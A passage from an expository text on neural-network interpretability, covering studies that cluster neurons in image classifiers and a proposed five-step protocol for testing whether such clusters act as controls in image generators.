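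A further experiment shows that this kind of structure has little to do with nameable features. Filan and colleagues trained ten networks to memorize 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. Each network was easier to divide into groups than all 50 of its shuffled copies. Random noise contains no eyes or trees, so these groups can't have corresponded to anything people would recognise.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested what the clusters do. They used similar clusterings, based on either weights or correlations between activations, and divided each cluster by layer. They then compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. In one test, they ablated each group and measured the loss of accuracy. In another, they searched for an image that strongly activated the whole group, assuming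 that units with related functions should respond to the same image.

To combine the results for $n$ groups, they computed

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the group's rank among its random counterparts, on a scale from 0 to 1, with low values for the strongest effects. If the clusters were no different from random groups, $F$ would be about 0.98. A cluster that beats all 19 random groups has $p$ = 0.025 and adds about 3.7 to the sum, so a few excellent clusters can raise $F$ even if the rest are ordinary.

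In ResNet18, the clusters based on weights across the whole network had an $F$ of 1.42 for loss of accuracy, but ablating a typical one did about 14% less damage than ablating a typical random group. In VGG-16, $F$ was 2.54, and ablating a typical cluster did roughly 50% more damage than ablating a random group. Clustering therefore helped find some important groups, but membership in a cluster did not guarantee importance.

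The results for meaning were weaker. If a cluster handled dogs, ablating it should hurt recognition of dogs more than recognition of cars. Hod and colleagues measured the gap between the most and least affected classes and found that it was often smaller for clusters than for random groups. The clusters did better in the search for a single activating image, which suggests that their units respond to related visual features, but that these features don't match the object classes.

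Hod and colleagues report no clear difference between clustering by weights and clustering by activations. The exception is a VGG network trained on small photographs, where $F$ for the activating-image test was 1.00 and 1.46 for the two weight-based clusterings, but 2.34 and 2.67 for the two activation-based ones. Part of this gap may come from the test, which rewards groups that a single image can activate together. The activation-based method is likely to produce such groups because it tends to cluster units that are strongly active on the same inputs.

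They squared the correlations, which also creates a problem for control. Units with a correlation of 0.9 and units with −0.9 both get a link of 0.81, so two units can join the same cluster even if one brightens a face whenever the other darkens it. Doubling both may then have little effect.

Both studies mainly examined image classifiers, where damage is easy to measure because each image has one correct answer. A generator's output has no correct answer to compare it with. Among the experiments in the opening table, the closest equivalent is Turri and colleagues' comparison with random channels. Their results varied so much between models that a finding for one generator may not hold for another.

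### A protocol for testing clusters as controls

A test of whether clusters work as controls could follow five steps.

1. Divide the latent codes or prompts into two sets. Use one set to compute the descriptors, choose the layer, algorithm and K, and write down what each cluster seems to do. Then fix these choices and take all measurements on the other set. This is especially important if someone chose K by eye, because the clusters will look best on the images that guided the choice.

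2. For each cluster, draw random groups with the same number of channels from the same layer. Equal numbers aren't always enough, because a cluster of strong channels will change more than a random group of weak ones. Besserve and colleagues average an influence map over all its pixels to get a single number for the size of a group's effect, and one could match the random groups on that number too. It also matters how many random groups there are. With 19 per cluster, a meaningless cluster has a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all. Among 68 clusters, the number in Broad's face generator, three or four would do so by luck. To keep the chance of even one false success below 5%, each cluster would need at least 1,359 random groups. A cheaper plan is to start with 19 and spend more only on the clusters that pass, using new samples.

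3. Use several interventions, such as ablation, multiplication by 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and hybridization, because a single extreme setting can mislead, as with the church behind the trees. A good control should affect the same feature each time, and small changes in opposite directions should have opposite effects.

4. Measure the change per pixel inside and outside the target region, with a mask that doesn't come from the clusters under test. To keep weak interventions from looking precise, adjust the strengths until the cluster and the random groups cause the same change inside the region, then compare the changes outside it. If both change the eyes by 10 units per pixel, but the cluster changes the rest of the face by 2 and the random groups by 8, the cluster is the more precise control. Lighting and age affect the whole picture, so for such features one would have to ask whether other attributes,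 such as identity or expression, stay the same.

5. Ask people to name the changes without telling them which groups are random. One set of participants sees images before and after an intervention and describes the difference. Other participants then see new pairs from the same groups and choose the matching description from five options. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the clusters should beat the random groups as well as that figure. If order could influence the answers, each pair should appear both ways round, as Bağcı and colleagues did when three vision-language models judged their features. Such models could help to screen a large number of clusters, but the final test needs people.
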